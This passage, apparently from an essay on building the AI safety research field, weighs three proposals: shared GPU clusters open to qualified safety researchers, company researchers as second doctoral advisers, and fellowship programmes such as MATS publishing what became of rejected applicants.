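Funders could also pay for shared computers and the engineers who run them, and open the computers to any qualified safety researcher, regardless of who funds their work. CAIS's cluster shows that a few hundred GPUs can support a lot of good work on existing models, but also that access can narrow when a single organisation runs the cluster. Chips age quickly (the A100 dates from 2020), so funders might do better to give researchers money to rent the newest ones. Some would spend the money on students instead, arguing that an extra million dollars of computing makes little difference next to a company's budget.

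Third, universities could appoint company researchers as second advisers. Joint supervision was already common among the Berkeley students, and an adviser from a company could bring knowledge of current models that few professors have. Students would get some of the benefits of a company fellowship and keep the time to choose their own problems, but the company might gain influence over what they study and publish. A university could give the academic adviser the final word on the dissertation, but it could not make a company share information about an unreleased model, and a student whose project depended on that information would be in a weak position.

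Fellowship programmes and doctoral departments could publish what happened to everyone who applied, including those they rejected. MATS would learn the most from this, because so many people reached its final stage in 2026 that it must have many rejected finalists to compare with its fellows. Tracing applicants would take years, and some would refuse to reply. Programmes also have little reason to try, because they might find that most of the people they rejected did just as well.
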